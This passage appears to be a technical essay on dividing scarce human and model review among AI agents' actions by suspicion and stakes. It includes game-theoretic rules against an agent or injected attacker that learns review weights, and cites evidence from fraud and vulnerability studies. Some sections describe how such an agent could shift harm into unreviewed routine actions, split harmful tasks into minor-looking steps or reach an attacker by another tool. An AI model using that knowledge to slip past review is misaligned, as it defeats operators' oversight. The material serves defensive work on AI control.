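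The priority rule can determine when a second reviewer is worthwhile. If each reviewer independently prevents a loss with probability *d*, the first averts pdL and the second averts a further pd(1 − d)L. The expected loss needed to justify a second review is therefore 1/(1 − d) times that needed for the first, or five times if *d* is 80%. Reviewers with similar training will often miss the same things, so the true multiple is probably higher.

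### Matching the form to the conditions

A team starting with no labelled actions or record of losses should use fixed rules and a small decision table. It can write both in a day from what it already knows about its systems. It should also record the suspicion score and the stakes grade separately for every action, including those it does not review, because it will need them later to calibrate the scores and set the weights.

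Ranking actions by the product of probability and harm weight suits a team that reviews actions after the fact, has a fixed number of hours and can work from a complete list. It makes the best use of those hours if the probabilities and weights are roughly right. A tenfold error in either can remove nearly all of the gain over ranking by suspicion alone, as in the earlier examples. A team that doubts its probabilities but trusts the monitor's ranking would do better to divide its reviews among the tiers.

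When someone must decide before the agent can continue, thresholds for each tier are the natural choice, with k carried over from recent days. A model reviewer can handle thousands of requests, so volume matters less and a table like Codex's may be better. The table gives the agent and the user a reason they can act on for each refusal.

Tables also suit organisations in which several departments share responsibility for the risk. The legal department can set the response to a possible leak without agreeing with the engineers on a number for its harm. Comparing the estimated pL of the departments' cells will show whether one is reviewing trivial cases while another lets serious ones through.

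If an action could cause a loss that the organisation can't tolerate, the operator should either block it or review it every time, depending on how often agents have a legitimate reason to take it. If they often do, the operator should require review but narrowly define the class of actions it covers. On the 10,000-action day, requiring review of ten typical critical actions would displace only about one other review, because the ranking already selects nine in ten of them.

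Most operators will end up combining forms, and then the order of the rules matters. Refusals should come before exemptions, so that a careless exemption can't cancel them. In Codex's network rules, for example, a deny rule always overrides an allow rule. Mandatory reviews come next, and the remaining reviews go to the highest-ranked of the other actions.

The exempt actions need some checking too, but random human review is a poor way to do it. By the 3/*n* limit described earlier, even 300 checks that found nothing harmful could not rule out 90 harmful actions a day among 9,000 exempt ones. Reviewers are much more likely to find an action that should not have been exempt if a monitor that needs little compute scores all the exempt actions and they review only the highest-scoring ones.

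## Allowing for an agent that knows the weights

The basic ranking rule treats the probability of harm, p, as a fixed property of each action. That is reasonable for mistakes, which don't depend on how closely anyone is watching, but not when whoever causes the harm can choose where to cause it. On the 10,000-action day, ranking by pL sends no routine actions to review. An agent with a harmful aim, or an outsider who controls the agent through planted instructions, could learn this and cause harm through routine actions. Last month's probabilities would then be wrong because the rule had changed them.

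The game-theoretic way to deal with this is to drop p and find the review rates that leave the attacker the least to gain, assuming the attacker knows how often reviewers check each class of action. The attacker is whoever picks the harmful action, whether the agent or a person directing it.

### The equalising rule

In the simplest version of the game, the attacker picks a class and takes one harmful action in it. The monitor provides no useful scores, so every action in a class looks the same. The operator reviews a random share *r* of each class, and reviewing the harmful action always prevents the loss. The game is zero-sum, meaning that the attacker gains what the operator loses. The attacker therefore gains (1 − r)L on average from attacking a class with stakes L.

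If one class offered the attacker more than the others, the operator could move some reviews to it and reduce the attacker's best option. The operator runs out of such improvements only when every class that gets any reviews offers the same gain, *v*:

(1 − r)L = v, so r = 1 − v/L

Where L is below v, the attacker would gain less than v even with no reviews at all, so reviewing that class would be a waste. The value of v comes from the budget. With 100 critical actions, 900 sensitive ones and 100 reviews,

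100(1 − v/1,000) + 900(1 − v/30) = 100

which gives v = 29.9. Reviewers check 97% of critical actions, 0.3% of sensitive ones (about three a day) and no routine ones. An attacker gains an expected 29.9 from either of the top two classes and 1 from a routine action.

This is a small case of a Stackelberg security game, in which a defender commits to a plan and an attacker observes it before choosing a target. *Computing optimal randomized resource allocations for massive security games* (Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues, 2009) defines the attack set as the targets that offer the attacker the highest payoff. Here the attack set consists of the critical and sensitive classes. The paper was motivated by the problem of assigning air marshals to about 29,000 flights a day, where an attacker could use a predictable schedule to decide which flights to target.

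*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) uses a similar formula for auditing people who may misreport their circumstances to get a benefit. The chance of an audit is the payment claimed minus a constant, divided by the penalty for lying. Claims below the constant are not audited. If the penalty equals the payment, the formula is the same as 1 − v/L.

Leaving a whole class of actions unreviewed can be the best use of a limited review budget. *Network Inspection Using Heterogeneous Sensors for Detecting Strategic Attacks* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion for a different game, in which a defender facing enough simultaneous attacks should leave some parts of a network completely unmonitored. In the 10,000-action example, an attacker whom the rule pushes into routine actions does 1 unit of harm instead of 1,000. Reviewing any routine actions would make sense only if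 the operator could do about 970 reviews a day.

### Comparison with auditors' sampling

Financial auditors also have to choose a few items from many of very different sizes. One of their methods, monetary-unit sampling, treats each dollar as a separate item to draw. In an example from *How does monetary unit sampling work* (2016), an auditor wants 96 records from accounts worth $300,000, and so picks one dollar in every $3,125. A $40 transaction has 40 chances in 3,125 of being selected, or about 1.3%, while any transaction of $3,125 or more is certain to be selected.

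When applied to agents, the method makes each action's chance of review proportional to its stakes. The day's stakes total 136,000, so 100 reviews allow one for every 1,360 units of stakes, and a critical action has a 74% chance of review. The table compares the attacker's best expected gain under this method and three others. Under the fixed order, the attacker can predict which actions reviewers will reach.

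| Reviews a day | Uniform random review | In proportion to stakes | Fixed order, highest stakes first | Equalising rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 995 | 632 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 100 | 990 | 265 | 30 | 29.9 |
| 500 | 950 | 20 | 30 | 16.6 |

With 100 reviews, sampling in proportion to stakes is far better than uniform sampling, but it still lets the attacker do nearly nine times as much harm as the equalising rule does. It uses about 26 reviews on sensitive and routine actions while a quarter of the critical ones go unchecked. That isn't a fault in an audit, where the aim is to estimate the total error in the accounts. HighBond's *Monetary unit sampling*, a guide for users of audit software, says that the method works best when overstatements are more likely than understatements. An understated item has fewer recorded dollars and so is less likely to be drawn, just as an action whose stakes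 are graded too low gets too few reviews.

The fixed order does almost as well as the equalising rule at 100 reviews, because the budget happens to cover the critical class exactly. At 50 and 500 reviews, the budget runs out partway through a class, so the attacker can pick an action that reviewers will not reach. Most of the benefit of randomising therefore comes from the class where the budget runs out.

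Now add the monitor's scores back, and suppose the attacker chooses the class but its harmful action gets the same spread of scores as other harmful actions in that class. Ranking by pL then does better than the equalising rule. It would miss 1.9% of harmful actions in the critical class and 57% in the sensitive class, so the attacker's best gain would be 19, compared with 29.9 under the equalising rule. Ranking by suspicion alone would miss 57% in every class and allow a gain of 574.

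Now suppose the monitor's scores cannot distinguish the harmful action from benign ones. Ranking by pL leaves nine of the 100 critical actions unreviewed, giving the attacker a gain of 90. The equalising rule still limits the gain to 29.9 because it does not use the scores. It is best seen as a safeguard in case the monitor cannot recognise the attack.

### Experiments with alert queues

Security researchers who have studied the same problem in queues of alerts are especially critical of strict priority orders. In *Get Your Workload in Order* (2018), Yan, Li and colleagues modelled audits of a hospital's patient records. On a typical workday, staff at Vanderbilt University Medical Center opened records about 1.8 million times and set off more than 30,000 alerts, for example by viewing the record of a neighbour or a colleague. The auditor in their model limits the time spent on each type of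 alert and draws the order of the types at random. Each potential snooper knows the policy and either picks one record to open or gives up.

They tested this on 28 days of hospital logs, with seven types of alert, and on 1,000 credit applications. One alternative they tested was to review as many alerts as possible of the type linked to the most damaging attacks, then move on to the next type. This did very badly because attackers could choose a type further down the list. On the hospital data, the randomised policy needed a budget of only 90 reviews, less than a quarter of the average number of alerts, to deter every simulated attacker.

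In *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack*, Tong, Laszka and colleagues (2019) gave the attacker more information and more time. Their attacker sees every outstanding alert, knows the defender's policy and past choices, and attacks over many rounds. They trained neural networks to find a good response for each side, added it to that side's set of strategies, recalculated each side's best random mixture of strategies, and repeated this until neither side could improve much.

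They tested it on recorded network traffic with seven kinds of attack. False alarms averaged about 92,000 per half-hour, and the defender could investigate between 500 and 1,500 alerts. The learned policy reduced the defender's loss by about half compared with spreading reviews evenly over the types of alert, which itself did much better than following the detection software's built-in priorities.

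The published alert counts suggest why the built-in priorities failed. The top priority level alone produced about 48,000 false alarms per half-hour, over 30 times the largest budget. Four of the seven attacks set off no alerts at that level, so a defender who worked strictly down the list would never have reached them.

This is good evidence against a strict order whose top level is too big to finish, but weaker evidence against weighting by stakes, because the stakes varied little. The losses from the seven network attacks ranged only from 1.4 to 6.0, and the attackers' benefits in the hospital study only from 10 to 27. Pushing an attacker into a lower class achieves much more when stakes differ a thousandfold. A fixed order that covers the whole top class can then be nearly optimal, as in the table above.

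Later work has improved the learning method more than the model. In *SAC-AP*, Chavali, Gupta and Saxena (2022) reran the network and card-fraud tests with an algorithm that rewards a policy for staying unpredictable. On the network data, it reduced the defender's loss by a further 21% with 500 reviews, 17% with 1,000 and 5% with 1,500. Their headline figure of 30% comes from a case where the defender had assumed the attacker was twice as strong as it really was. All the attackers in these experiments were simulated, and none was an AI agent.

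Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, propose using security games to oversee AI, including to divide scarce reviewers among areas such as coding and medicine. They note that the US Coast Guard, the Federal Air Marshal Service and Los Angeles airport have long used such games. They report no experiments, and they list unknown and shifting payoffs as a main obstacle.

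### Which assumptions fit AI agents

The zero-sum game assumes that the attacker wants whatever hurts the operator most. A real attacker may instead want one particular file that the operator considers unimportant. The equalising rule still limits the expected loss from any single harmful action to 29.9, whatever the attacker's reason for taking it. This limit depends on correct stakes, so an attacker can exceed it by finding an action whose stakes were graded too low.

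It also depends on reviews reliably preventing losses. If a review prevents a loss only 80% of the time, an attack on a critical action gains at least 200 even when reviewers check every critical action. The operator should then spend the whole budget on critical actions, and improving the reviews would help more than improving the randomisation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly recommends better detection or better targeting over more audits of companies that hold personal data.

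Much of the auditing's success in the hospital model comes from punishment. Employees who might lose their jobs will leave records alone even when the chance of an audit is well below 100%. Das and colleagues prove that, in their model, a larger penalty can only help the auditor. It's much less clear what an agent loses when a reviewer catches it. The operator can end the session or withdraw a permission, but an agent might not act to avoid either.

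Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, treat training as the penalty. When an auditor catches a bad answer, a training update makes the agent less likely to give similar answers. The agent adapts gradually and does not need to reason about punishment. The researchers trained one model to write code and another to check it, while a third program kept adjusting the rewards of both. This reduced made-up answers on programming tests by up to 52%.

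Their analysis also has a warning for anyone who lets reviewers decide how much to check. In the simple version of their game, the auditor compares the reward for a catch with the cost of looking. The auditing rate at which neither side would want to change is

chance of audit = extra benefit from misbehaving / (reward for good behaviour − reward when caught)

A harsher penalty makes the denominator larger, so the auditor checks less often. The rate of misbehaviour at that point does not change, because it depends only on the auditor's rewards. An operator can avoid this by fixing the review rates in advance and keeping to them even when reviewers find nothing. However, *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) shows that random inspection can sometimes be worthwhile even when the person hiring an AI agent cannot commit to a rate.

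The assumption that attacks are one-off fits AI agents worst, because an agent can take the same kind of harmful action thousands of times. Repetition helps reviewers somewhat. In an example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, one audit has a 32% chance of finding a given fault, and three audits have a 69% chance. But if reviewers never check a class of actions, repetition helps only the attacker.

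Suppose the attacker keeps going until a reviewer first catches a harmful action, after which the operator shuts the agent down. The expected number of successes before that is (1 − r)/r, so the expected gain is L(1 − r)/r. Under the equalising rule, an attacker could gain about 9,000 units from sensitive actions and an unlimited amount from routine ones. To make the classes equally attractive to this attacker, the operator should set

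r = L / (L + w)

where the budget determines *w*, the attacker's total expected gain. With 100 reviews, w is 792, and reviewers check about 56 critical actions, 33 sensitive ones and 11 routine ones a day.

When r is small, this formula is almost proportional to stakes, so the auditors' method is a much better choice against a persistent attacker, who could gain at most about 1,360 under it. But a single attack on a critical action would succeed 44% of the time under the new rates, for an expected 442 units, compared with 29.9 under the equalising rule. If one success would be a disaster, as with stolen model weights, the operator should plan for the single attack. The operator should review some actions in every class when the concern is small thefts that add up.

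An agent could learn the weights if they are in a code repository it can read. Kim and colleagues recommend assuming that part of any audit policy will leak, since a policy that works after a leak should also work without one. *Simplifying Urban Network Security Games* notes that the best defence in a zero-sum game is the same whether or not the attacker observes it. In such a game, the operator therefore loses nothing by revealing the audit rates. The operator must still keep secret which individual actions the random draw selects, so the system should make the draw after the agent acts.

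### Randomising without wasting reviews

Randomising which actions get reviewed loses the least value near the cut-off for review. On the 10,000-action day, 90 critical actions tie at a priority of 0.1, and only 81 of them can be reviewed. Choosing the 81 at random loses nothing, whereas taking them in order of arrival would let an attacker avoid review by waiting until late in the day. When priorities differ, the operator can raise the chance of review gradually from 0% to 100% as priority goes from, say, half the cut-off to twice the cut-off. Reviews of actions in this range are worth similar amounts, so swapping one for another loses little. Actions far above the cut-off should still always be reviewed.

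The operator should also reserve part of the review budget for random reviews in every class. Suppose ten of the 100 reviews are reserved, five for routine actions and five for sensitive ones. If they replace the ten lowest-ranked reviews, the expected loss averted falls by at most 1.0 units from 51.5. But those ten reviews were of critical actions, so dropping them raises the number of unreviewed critical actions from nine to 19. A team that worries about a single severe attack should find extra reviewer time for the reserve instead.

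A few random reviews will usually miss rare harm, but they can show when harm has become common. GAO's June 2026 audit manual uses a sample of 45 items, chosen at random without regard to their dollar value. If none of the 45 breaks the rule being tested, the auditor can be 90% confident that fewer than 5% of all items do. At five reviews a day, a sample of 45 takes nine days. If an attacker made 1% of routine actions harmful, 30 days of reviews at that rate would have a 78% chance of finding at least one harmful action.

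The reserve also limits how much harm the persistent attacker can do. With one routine action in 1,800 going to review, the attacker can expect about 1,800 successes before the first catch, for a loss of 1,800 units. That is still serious, but without reviews there would be no limit. After a catch, reviewers need to search for similar actions, since one caught at random probably means many others got through.

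When an agent's behaviour shifts towards low-tier actions, the operator should recheck the stakes grades before changing the weights. The shift may mean that the rule is working and an attacker has settled for minor harm. It may also mean that some low-tier action can do far more damage than its grade suggests, or that the agent has split a harmful task into steps that each look minor. An agent can make this shift without knowing the weights. In Owiredu-Ashley's tests, an agent that had lost its email tool reached the attacker's address through a calendar invitation.

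A rise in suspicion scores within one low tier is a useful warning sign, as is a sudden increase in an agent's use of a tool it rarely needed before. Reviewers can then regrade the most common actions behind the change from scratch, based on the worst each could do. If a grade was too low, correcting it moves every future action of that kind up the ranking, which helps more than a few extra random reviews.

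### Agents that err without intent

There is a good argument against doing much of this. Anthropic has reported no cases of an agent pursuing a goal of its own in practice, and an agent that makes a mistake isn't choosing its actions to exploit the weights. When the aim is to catch mistakes, each review assigned at random could instead have gone to an action with a higher expected loss.

Guarding against an agent that knows the weights means averting less harm from mistakes. If all harm on the 10,000-action day came from mistakes, the equalising rule would avert 45.6 units, 11% less than the 51.5 from ranking by pL. Sampling in proportion to stakes would avert only 34.8. Tong and colleagues found a similar trade-off in their fraud test. Against a greedy attacker, who always chose the most damaging attacks and ignored the defender's policy, the older method of Yan and colleagues beat theirs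 by 8% with a small review budget and by 13% with a large one. With the large budget, however, an attacker who did respond to the policy could raise the older method's losses by nearly 18%.

In the 10,000-action example, the operator can get most of the protection while giving up less by reviewing every critical action. This averts 47.0 units a day from mistakes and limits a one-off attacker to 30. Compared with ranking by pL, it averts 4.5 fewer units a day from mistakes but 60 more on each attack the monitor cannot recognise, so it is worthwhile if such attacks happen more often than about once every 13 days. Few operators would expect them that often from their own agents, though they might be more frequent for an agent that reads email from strangers all day. If unrecognised attacks are much rarer, it is better to rank by pL, break ties at random and keep a small reserve.

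The argument from intent is incomplete, because an agent's behaviour can adapt to review without anyone planning it. Agarwal and colleagues say that a model has an incentive towards some behaviour if training makes that behaviour more likely, whether or not the model reasons about rewards. If a developer trains an agent on what reviewers find, training would discourage harmful shortcuts in the classes that reviewers check, but not elsewhere. After several rounds, the remaining harm would be concentrated in the classes with the least review, much as if the agent had known the weights. A developer who uses review findings in training therefore has a reason to keep a random reserve even if nobody suspects the agent of hiding anything.

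## Measuring how much safety the weighting adds

In the 10,000-action example, ranking by pL prevents nearly twice as much loss as ranking by suspicion alone, but the example's probabilities and stakes are invented. Operators have to test both rules on real actions to find out how much the weighting would help with their own agents.

### Running both rules on the same log

The test needs a log of past actions, each with the suspicion score and stakes grade it had at the time. The operator applies both rules to this log with the same review budget, preferably measured in minutes, because the same number of reviews may take very different amounts of time.

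Using scores from a later date to test a rule would include information that nobody had when the decision was due. *Ties at the Top* (Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2026) compared ways to rank software vulnerabilities and avoided this problem by reconstructing each score as it stood on a fixed day after publication. One vulnerability's predicted probability of attack rose from 3.5% on the seventh day to 63.8% on the thirtieth.

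Real logs contain few known harmful actions, so the operator adds staged ones. Each tier should get the same number, since a realistic mix would leave the critical tier almost empty. Fifty per tier would be enough to distinguish a recall of 43% from one of 98%, the two rules' recalls for critical actions in the example. Distinguishing 43% from 50% would take several hundred per tier.

The operator should set each rule's cut-off on the original log before checking which staged actions exceed it. If 150 staged actions were mixed into the log first, they could fill a budget of 100 reviews. The operator should also state how ties at the cut-off are handled. In the example, 90 critical actions are tied for the last 81 reviews under the pL ranking, so a staged action with the same priority should count as 0.9 of a catch.

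The main result is the expected loss averted per day, which is a sum over tiers:

loss averted = Σ (harmful actions per day × recall × d × L)

The number of harmful actions per day comes from each tier's base rate, so staging equal numbers of actions in each tier doesn't distort the total. The operator should also report recall for each tier, because the total doesn't show low recall in individual tiers, such as the pL ranking's zero recall for routine actions. The report should also include the number of false alarms per harmful action caught, which in the example is about nine times as high under the pL ranking.

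This test favours the stakes-weighted rule if the operator measures losses with the same weights the rule uses. In the earlier example, the operator assumed a loss of 1,000 for critical actions when the real loss was 100. The test would then show a gain of 89%, when the true gain was 9%.

The operator should therefore repeat the calculation with severity labels from people who have not seen the weights. These labelers could run each staged action in a disposable copy of the system and record the damage. An existing scale such as Owiredu-Ashley's would also be independent of the weights, though it ignores how sensitive the asset is. If most of the advantage disappears with the independent labels, the operator should re-examine the weights before relying on the rule.

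### Using live incidents and random reviews

Staged actions may not resemble real harm, so operators will also want evidence from live work, which takes much longer to collect. In the example, a critical harm occurs about once every 21 days, and slightly more than half of these harms would be selected for review by the pL ranking but not by the suspicion-only rule. If a team reviewed all 190 actions a day that either rule selects, it would find a critical harm that only the pL ranking selects about once every 38 days, so finding five would take more than six months. OpenAI's monitoring record suggests that serious harm may be far rarer in practice.

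Reviewing both lists also reveals nothing about harm that neither rule selects. Random reviews can estimate it if the team knows the chance *q* that the draw would pick each action. A harmful action that had one chance in 1,800 of selection stands for about 1,800 harmful actions, so the estimate is

loss missed = sum of L/*q* over the harmful actions found

Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. It is correct on average even if the monitor's scores are worthless, because that depends only on how the team drew the sample. If reviewers recognise only half of the harmful actions they see, the team should double the result.

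However, a single estimate can be far from the average. In the example, the pL ranking leaves 12.4 units of expected loss a day unreviewed. The table shows how accurately a year of ten extra random reviews a day would measure that loss.

| How the team draws ten reviews a day | Standard error after a year (units a day) |
|---|---|
| Uniformly from all unreviewed actions | 55 |
| Five routine and five sensitive | 11 |
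| In proportion to L√p | 9 |

Uniform sampling does badly because a single missed critical action would add nearly a million units to the estimate. Dividing the reviews between the two lower tiers avoids this, but leaves out the 0.9 units a day from the nine critical actions that the ranking skips. The last method minimises the estimate's variance, which is roughly the sum of pL²/q. It works best when p is accurate, but the estimate is still correct on average when p is wrong, as long as every action has some chance of being selected.

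An error of 9 units on a loss of 12.4 is still large. Random reviews could reveal that a rule was missing hundreds of units a day, but they couldn't distinguish two rules that differed by only a few units. Finding no harmful routine actions would also be weak evidence that there were none. With five reviews of routine actions a day, the team would have a 42% chance of finding no harmful ones in a year, even if the agents had taken about 1,500.

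### Evidence from payment fraud

No published study appears to compare stakes-weighted and suspicion-only review of AI agents on the same actions with the same budget. Ben-Levi and colleagues use a suitable budget. They tell the monitor that auditors will check only the top 1% of scores, so a false alarm uses up a review that might have stopped an attack. However, their labels don't record how much harm each attack would do. Park and colleagues included severity in their test of chatbot answers, but they planted the errors themselves and the test didn't involve agents taking actions.

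The closest real-world parallel is payment fraud. A model scores each transaction, analysts can check only a few, and the amount of money shows how much is at stake. *Value Detection Rate* (Dervovic, Amiri and Cashmore, 2023) describes an industry measure based on the money saved, unlike the measures common in academic research.

*Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection* (Wu, 2026) makes almost exactly the comparison needed here. Wu trained a model to recognise fraud, then ranked transactions by its score and again by score times amount, with the same number of alerts each time. The datasets were IEEE-CIS, which contains real online purchases, and Sparkov, which is synthetic. The table gives the share of fraudulent money in the flagged transactions.

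| Share of transactions flagged | IEEE-CIS, score alone | IEEE-CIS, score × amount | Sparkov, score alone | Sparkov, score × amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 9.2% | 27.4% | 97.0% | 98.0% |
| 1% | 18.8% | 38.4% | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| 2% | 34.4% | 51.6% | 99.7% | 99.8% |

On the real purchases in IEEE-CIS, weighting by amount tripled the money caught with the smallest of these budgets and increased it by half with the largest. On the synthetic Sparkov data, it made almost no difference. Much of this contrast comes from how the budgets compare with the number of frauds. Flagging 1% of the Sparkov test set gives about 5,600 alerts for 2,145 frauds, so a good model can flag nearly all of them with or without weighting. Flagging 1% of the IEEE-CIS test set gives about 1,200 alerts for 4,064 frauds, so most frauds go unflagged and the money caught depends more on which ones are chosen.

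The gain came with more false alarms. With 1% of transactions flagged, the fraudulent share of the flagged money fell from 89% to 33% on IEEE-CIS and from 47% to 25% on Sparkov. Wu also tried a compromise on IEEE-CIS, multiplying the score by the square root of the amount. This caught 33.5% of the fraudulent money. It achieved three-quarters of the gain from multiplying by the full amount, with less than two-fifths of the loss in average precision, which measures how well the ranking puts frauds first. Wu's scores were not calibrated probabilities, so a similar compromise might suit an operator whose monitor is also uncalibrated.

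Building the amounts into the model's training worked less well. The best version, which gave each fraud a training weight equal to its amount, caught 24.2% of the fraudulent money on IEEE-CIS. If the same holds for monitors, it would be better to train them to recognise harmful actions and weight their suspicion by potential harm after training.

Other fraud studies report even larger gains from weighting, but they do not hold the number of reviews fixed. *Ensemble of Example-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Decision Trees* (2015), for example, used transactions from a large European card processor and measured the share of fraud losses saved, after subtracting the cost of investigations. An ordinary random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, saved 33.4%. The same model saved 64.1% when the decision to investigate took each transaction's amount into account.

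Much of that increase probably came from investigating more transactions. Training a random forest on equal numbers of fraudulent and legitimate payments makes it more likely to flag payments as fraud. A forest trained this way saved 56.8% without using the amounts in its decisions. Compared with that model, weighting added about 7 percentage points instead of 31.

In one of the paper's loan datasets, taking account of each loan's costs reduced a single decision tree's savings from 19.3% to 10.5%. Single trees often give poor probability estimates, and multiplying those estimates by the size of the loan may have made the errors more expensive. The random forest saved 49.2% with weighting, almost the same as the 49.8% saved by the unweighted version trained on balanced data.

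*Predict-then-optimize or predict-and-optimize?*, by Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues, separates the two effects more clearly. They tested several kinds of threshold on nine datasets from fraud detection, marketing, customer retention and lending. With the usual threshold of 50%, an ordinary boosted-tree model saved an average of 13%. A single threshold based on average costs raised this to 35%, and a separate threshold for each case raised it to 41%. Most of the improvement therefore came from recognising that a missed case costs more than a false alarm. Adjusting for the stakes of each case added 6 points. The gains were similar for their other two ordinary models.

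In their results, separate thresholds helped less when models had already learned from the costs of individual cases during training, so that stakes were counted twice. For these models, with calibrated probabilities, the separate thresholds beat the average one on four datasets, tied on two and lost on three. For models trained only on average costs, they won on six, tied on two and lost on one, a direct-mail campaign where the models could barely predict who would respond. Weighting by stakes can't help much if the probabilities contain almost no information, and it may direct effort to the largest errors.

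*Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud* (Höppner, Baesens and colleagues, 2020) derives a threshold equal to the investigation cost divided by the transfer amount. This is the review threshold from earlier, assuming perfectly effective reviews. The paper doesn't test whether to use the threshold, because it applies it to every model and compares only ways of training. Its results on bank data do show why the measure of success matters. The model with the highest savings had the worst F1 score, a common measure that combines precision and recall and ignores the amounts.

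The study of 14 datasets that the derivation drew on did limit how many cases workers could handle. Vanderschueren and colleagues also measured profit across all budgets, from one case to every case. On that measure, the ranking trained on payoffs scored 0.600 and an ordinary classifier scored 0.555, a difference that could be due to chance. The advantage was clearer near the top of the list, as the derivation predicts.

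The fraud results are good evidence that the rule can work with real data, especially when reviewers can check only a fraction of the harmful cases. They are weaker evidence of how large the gain would be for AI agents. A bank knows the amount of every transaction, while an operator has to estimate how much harm an action could do and may be wrong by a factor of ten. Banks also have thousands of confirmed frauds to learn probabilities from. But the harm from agents' actions may vary more than the size of card payments, which would make the possible gain larger.

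### Evidence from software vulnerabilities

Security teams also have too little time to fix every software flaw at once, so they must choose which to fix first. Many use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) instead estimates the probability that someone will exploit the flaw in the next 30 days. Studies that compare the two systems roughly compare a ranking by stakes alone with one by probability alone, so they don't test a ranking by probability multiplied by stakes.

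Martinuz and Ceravolo used each system to select 5% of newly published vulnerabilities, 30 days after publication, and counted how many of those entered the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities in the next 180 days. Of the vulnerabilities published between mid-March and December 2025, 40 entered the catalogue. EPSS caught 16 of them and CVSS caught 5. For the first quarter of 2026, EPSS caught 3 of 11 and CVSS caught 4.

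The CVSS results depended heavily on how the researchers broke ties. In the 2025 group, 1,678 of the 1,919 places went to flaws that all scored 9.8, with ties broken in favor of the earliest published. The best choice among these flaws would have raised the CVSS total to 9, still below 16. In the 2026 group, different choices could have produced anywhere from 1 to 5 catches, so that result doesn't show which system was better. An operator with only three stakes tiers would have even more ties if it ranked by stakes alone.

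Earlier work found a larger difference in effort. According to *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023), fixing every vulnerability that CVSS rates 7 or higher would cover 82% of exploited vulnerabilities but require fixing 58.1% of all published ones. Using the third version of EPSS could achieve the same coverage by fixing 7.3%. *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (2025) found that attackers exploited 0.5% of the flaws selected by CVSS, compared with 4.9% of those selected by EPSS. It also reports that combining several methods could improve efficiency while keeping coverage high, which gives some support to using both kinds of information.

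These studies count exploited flaws and ignore how much damage each exploit did, which favours the system that predicts exploitation. In the 10,000-action example, reviewing only the critical actions would catch far fewer harmful actions than the suspicion-only rule but avert far more loss. The vulnerability results are a good reason to keep probability in the rule, but they provide little evidence about whether adding stakes to it would reduce losses.

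### What reviewers catch

The calculations so far mostly assume that reviewers recognise every harmful action they see. If reviewers recognise only a share d of those actions, each rule averts only d times the loss it would otherwise avert. The most direct evidence on d for agents' commands is the August 2026 study in which Anthropic inserted one dangerous command into each of 1,053 paid testers' sessions. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the evaluation measured.

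The table shows how much loss 100 reviews would avert in the 10,000-action example at the testers' detection rates and at auto mode's rate on the same commands. Auto mode has only one row because its rate, unlike the testers', did not fall as sessions got longer.

| Chance of stopping a harmful action | Suspicion-only rule | Ranked by pL |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (testers after 50 prompts) | 1.4 | 2.6 |
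| 13.6% (all testers) | 3.7 | 7.0 |
| 17% (testers early in a session) | 4.6 | 8.8 |
| 89% (auto mode) | 24.2 | 45.8 |

Weighting by stakes multiplies the averted loss by 1.9 in every row. Replacing the average tester with a reviewer as good as auto mode multiplies it by about 6.5. An operator whose reviewers perform like the testers should therefore improve the reviews first, even if the weights are ready.

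Weighting could also make reviewers less alert, because in the example the pL ranking gives them harmful actions only about a ninth as often. If their detection rate fell by almost half as a result, the weighting would gain nothing. With the fall from 17% to 5%, ranking by pL would avert only 2.6 units of harm, compared with 4.6 under the suspicion-only rule.

Every tester saw exactly one dangerous command, so the study doesn't show that a low rate of harmful actions caused the decline. Fatigue or the habit of approving could explain it. The testers were also not reviewing a selected queue, and specialists working on their own company's systems would probably do better. Operators can measure their own reviewers' detection rate by putting staged harmful actions into the queue without telling the reviewers which they are. Five a day for a month would give an estimate accurate to within about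 8 percentage points, and might help keep reviewers alert.

Using a model as the reviewer changes how many actions can be reviewed as well as the detection rate. If it could check 1,000 actions a day and stop 89% of the harmful ones among those, it would avert 46.0 units under the suspicion-only rule and 54.5 under the pL ranking. Weighting would then add 18%, compared with 89% when there are only 100 reviews. As automatic review becomes cheaper, the order of the queue matters less, except for cases that a person still needs to review.

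Those cases may be hard for people too. Auto mode allowed 116 of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study, and the testers stopped only 6 of them, or about 5%. The testers would have stopped about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's. Using both auto mode and the testers would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. An operator who adds a human check after a model should measure how many of the model's misses people catch, since people's overall detection rate could be misleading.

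### Severe harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It took Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded the sessions on the two scales described earlier, for severity and for how explicitly the user had asked for the harm. Harm with a severity of at least 7 out of 10 that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level tested.

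In one group of the comparison, users decided whether each action could proceed, and in the other, a classifier decided. Neither group had a limited number of reviews to divide between high-stakes and low-stakes actions, so the difference between the groups doesn't measure how much safety a stakes-weighted rule would add.

It is also uncertain how much of the difference the approvers caused. Users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have given their agents different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, which creates a selection problem like the one in Meta's RADAR results. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, of which 24 involved serious unrequested harm. If the safety system flagged 381 manual sessions and 1,000 auto-mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the modes were equally safe. The system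 could flag more auto-mode sessions if it also flagged attempts that auto mode had blocked. Anthropic's controlled study makes it likely that auto mode prevents more harm, but the production figures alone don't establish how much more.

To test the weighting, an operator could randomly assign sessions to the suspicion-only or the stakes-weighted rule, with the same reviewers and review time for each. Graders who didn't know which rule applied could then use a similar measure of severity to score a random sample of all the sessions, including those nobody flagged.
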